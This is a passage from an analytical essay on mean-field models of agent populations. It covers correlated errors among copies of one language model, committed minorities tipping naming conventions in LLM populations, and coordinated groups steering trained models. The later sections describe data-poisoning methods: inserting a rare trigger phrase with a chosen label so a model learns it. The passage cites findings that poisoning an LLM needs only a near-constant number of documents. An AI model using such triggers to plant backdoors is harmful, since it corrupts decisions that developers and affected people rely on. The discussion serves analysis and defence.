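by deviating, ignoring logarithms. The second term shrinks more slowly than the 1/√N error of the mean-field equilibrium itself . The first term grows with N. For it to fall to the size of the second, T has to be about N². With 1,000 agents that is a million rounds, or 12 days for software that acts once a second but over 2,700 years for daily commuters. This is a worst-case bound with unknown constants, and Yardim and colleagues also report successful tests on city traffic and Tor data. Still, a proof that learning converges doesn't show that a real population has had time to converge.

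All of this assumes one-period games. In longer games, the number of agents needed for the approximation can grow exponentially with the number of periods. Training agents in a simulator that differs from the real environment adds another difficulty. *Stationary Robust Mean-Field Games Under Model Mismatches* (Wang, 2026) has agents prepare for the worst case among a set of plausible environments, and gives an algorithm that provably finds an equilibrium under standard assumptions. But showing that this equilibrium approximates a finite game takes stabilising assumptions that ordinary mean-field games don't need.

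### Copies of one model

In the models above, each agent's luck is independent. Agents built on the same AI model have more in common. If they misread a situation in the same way, more copies add little independent information, just as more workers added little when their types were correlated.

Using different models is only a partial remedy. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies, so the correlation may not decrease as models improve.

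When agents are learning, the errors they share also move the average they are all learning about. In the two-road example, suppose 40% of the commuters use a navigation app that sends all its users the same way each day, and the others split evenly. One road then carries 70% of the traffic and takes 48 minutes, while the other takes 32. If the app picks the road at random each day, each road still averages 50% of the traffic over many days, but it carries either 70% or 30% on any given day.

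Conditioning on the shared factor, as with the blurred photographs, fully answers this objection when people can observe the factor. Given the app's choice, the share on each road varies by only about 0.4 percentage points. A shared blind spot in a language model is harder to handle. An analyst can measure it on tasks with known answers, but a new kind of task may reveal an error that nobody has seen before.

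Conditioning also leaves open who counts as an agent. One copy that takes a different road changes the traffic by a ten-thousandth, but a developer who changes the software moves 40% of it. The developer should therefore appear in the model as one large player, with the remaining commuters as the crowd. If a few companies supply most of the agents in a market, the result is closer to a game among those companies than to a mean field.

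### Committed minorities

A small group of agents that don't learn can change what the others learn. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) tested this with language models in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*. In populations of 24 to 200, randomly paired agents each picked a name from a shared list and scored if their picks matched. Each agent remembered only its own recent encounters, yet the populations settled on a common name. When the researchers added agents that always used a different name, the population switched to it once this minority reached a critical size, which varied by model.

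People behave similarly. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) found a tipping point at about 25% when groups of 20 to 30 people played a comparable game (*Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention*). The language models in the 2025 experiments date from 2023 and 2024, so their exact thresholds may not apply to current models.

A simple calculation shows why there is a threshold at all. Let each ordinary agent remember her last five partners and use whichever of two names at least three of them used. A share c of the population always uses the new name. If a share x of all agents use it in one round, the share in the next is

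c + (1 − c)(10x³ − 15x⁴ + 6x⁵),

where the second bracket is the probability that at least three of five random partners used it. When c is 10%, use of the new name settles at 11%, so the minority has persuaded almost nobody. When c is above 16.5%, the new name takes over completely. That means four agents out of 24, about 33 out of 200, or about 1,650 out of 10,000.

This calculation is itself a mean-field model, with the minority's share as a parameter and each ordinary agent still taking the average as given. In a large population, the objection therefore doesn't invalidate the approximation, though it does rule out assuming that everyone follows the same rule. A single agent matters only if the minority is within one member of the threshold.

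The reply depends on knowing the threshold, which is sensitive to details such as memory length. It drops from 16.5% to 11.1% if agents remember three partners instead of five. In a population of 24, chance can also tip the group when the minority is slightly below the threshold. An analyst also can't find the group's tendencies by testing agents one at a time. Ashery and colleagues found that populations could develop a strong preference for certain names even when individual agents showed no such preference. The analyst has to measure how an agent responds to different histories, because small differences in those responses accumulate as agents learn from one another.

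### People who coordinate their data

Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023) showed in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* that a small group can't always be ignored, even when a model learns from millions of people's data. In one of their strategies, the group's members add an unusual signal to their data, such as a rare phrase in a CV, and attach a label of their choice. They succeed to the extent that the trained model gives that label to anyone who uses the phrase.

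Let a be the group's share of the data and u the share of other people's records that already contain the phrase. If the model learns the best possible rule for the data it receives, the success rate is at least

1 − u(1 − a)/a.

Suppose a group has 1,000 members in a dataset of a million CVs and uses a phrase that one in 100,000 other people use. The guarantee is then 99%. The group makes up only 0.1% of the dataset, but the model's decision depends on the average label among CVs with the phrase, and 1,000 of those roughly 1,010 CVs belong to the group. If one in 1,000 other people used the phrase, the guarantee would fall almost to zero.

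Hardt and colleagues tested the theory on tens of thousands of CVs from a freelancing platform. Across more than 2,000 training runs of a language model, the results closely matched the predictions, and very small groups had substantial control. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024) found in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems* that by choosing where to insert a song in their playlists, fans who controlled less than 0.01% of the training data could get it up to 40 times as many recommendations as songs that appeared about equally often in the data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of harmful documents needed to poison a large language model did not grow with the size of the training dataset.

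The formula can be unreliable for tiny groups. If nobody else uses the phrase, it predicts complete success for a single contributor, although a real model may not learn anything from one record. In *The Role of Learning Algorithms in Collective Action*, Ben-Dov, Fawkes and colleagues (2024) found that a group's success depends heavily on the training method as well as on the group's size.

An analyst can treat the coordinated group as one player and calculate its weight in the data relevant to each decision. This works well when the group and the signal are known. It is much less useful as a precaution, because there are too many rare phrases to check them all in advance.

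A developer can instead limit influence during training with differential privacy. But if the guarantee lets one person change the probability of a result by at most a factor of e^ε, it lets k people acting together change it by up to e^(kε). With ε = 0.01, ten people can raise the probability by at most 11%, but for 1,000 people the limit is a factor of about 22,000, which is no protection. In *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025), Solanki, Bhange and colleagues found that a group does need more members to have the same effect on a model trained with differential privacy. To guarantee the same protection against 1,000 coordinated people as against ten, the developer would have to make ε about a hundred times smaller, and the extra noise would hide patterns that the model is supposed to learn.
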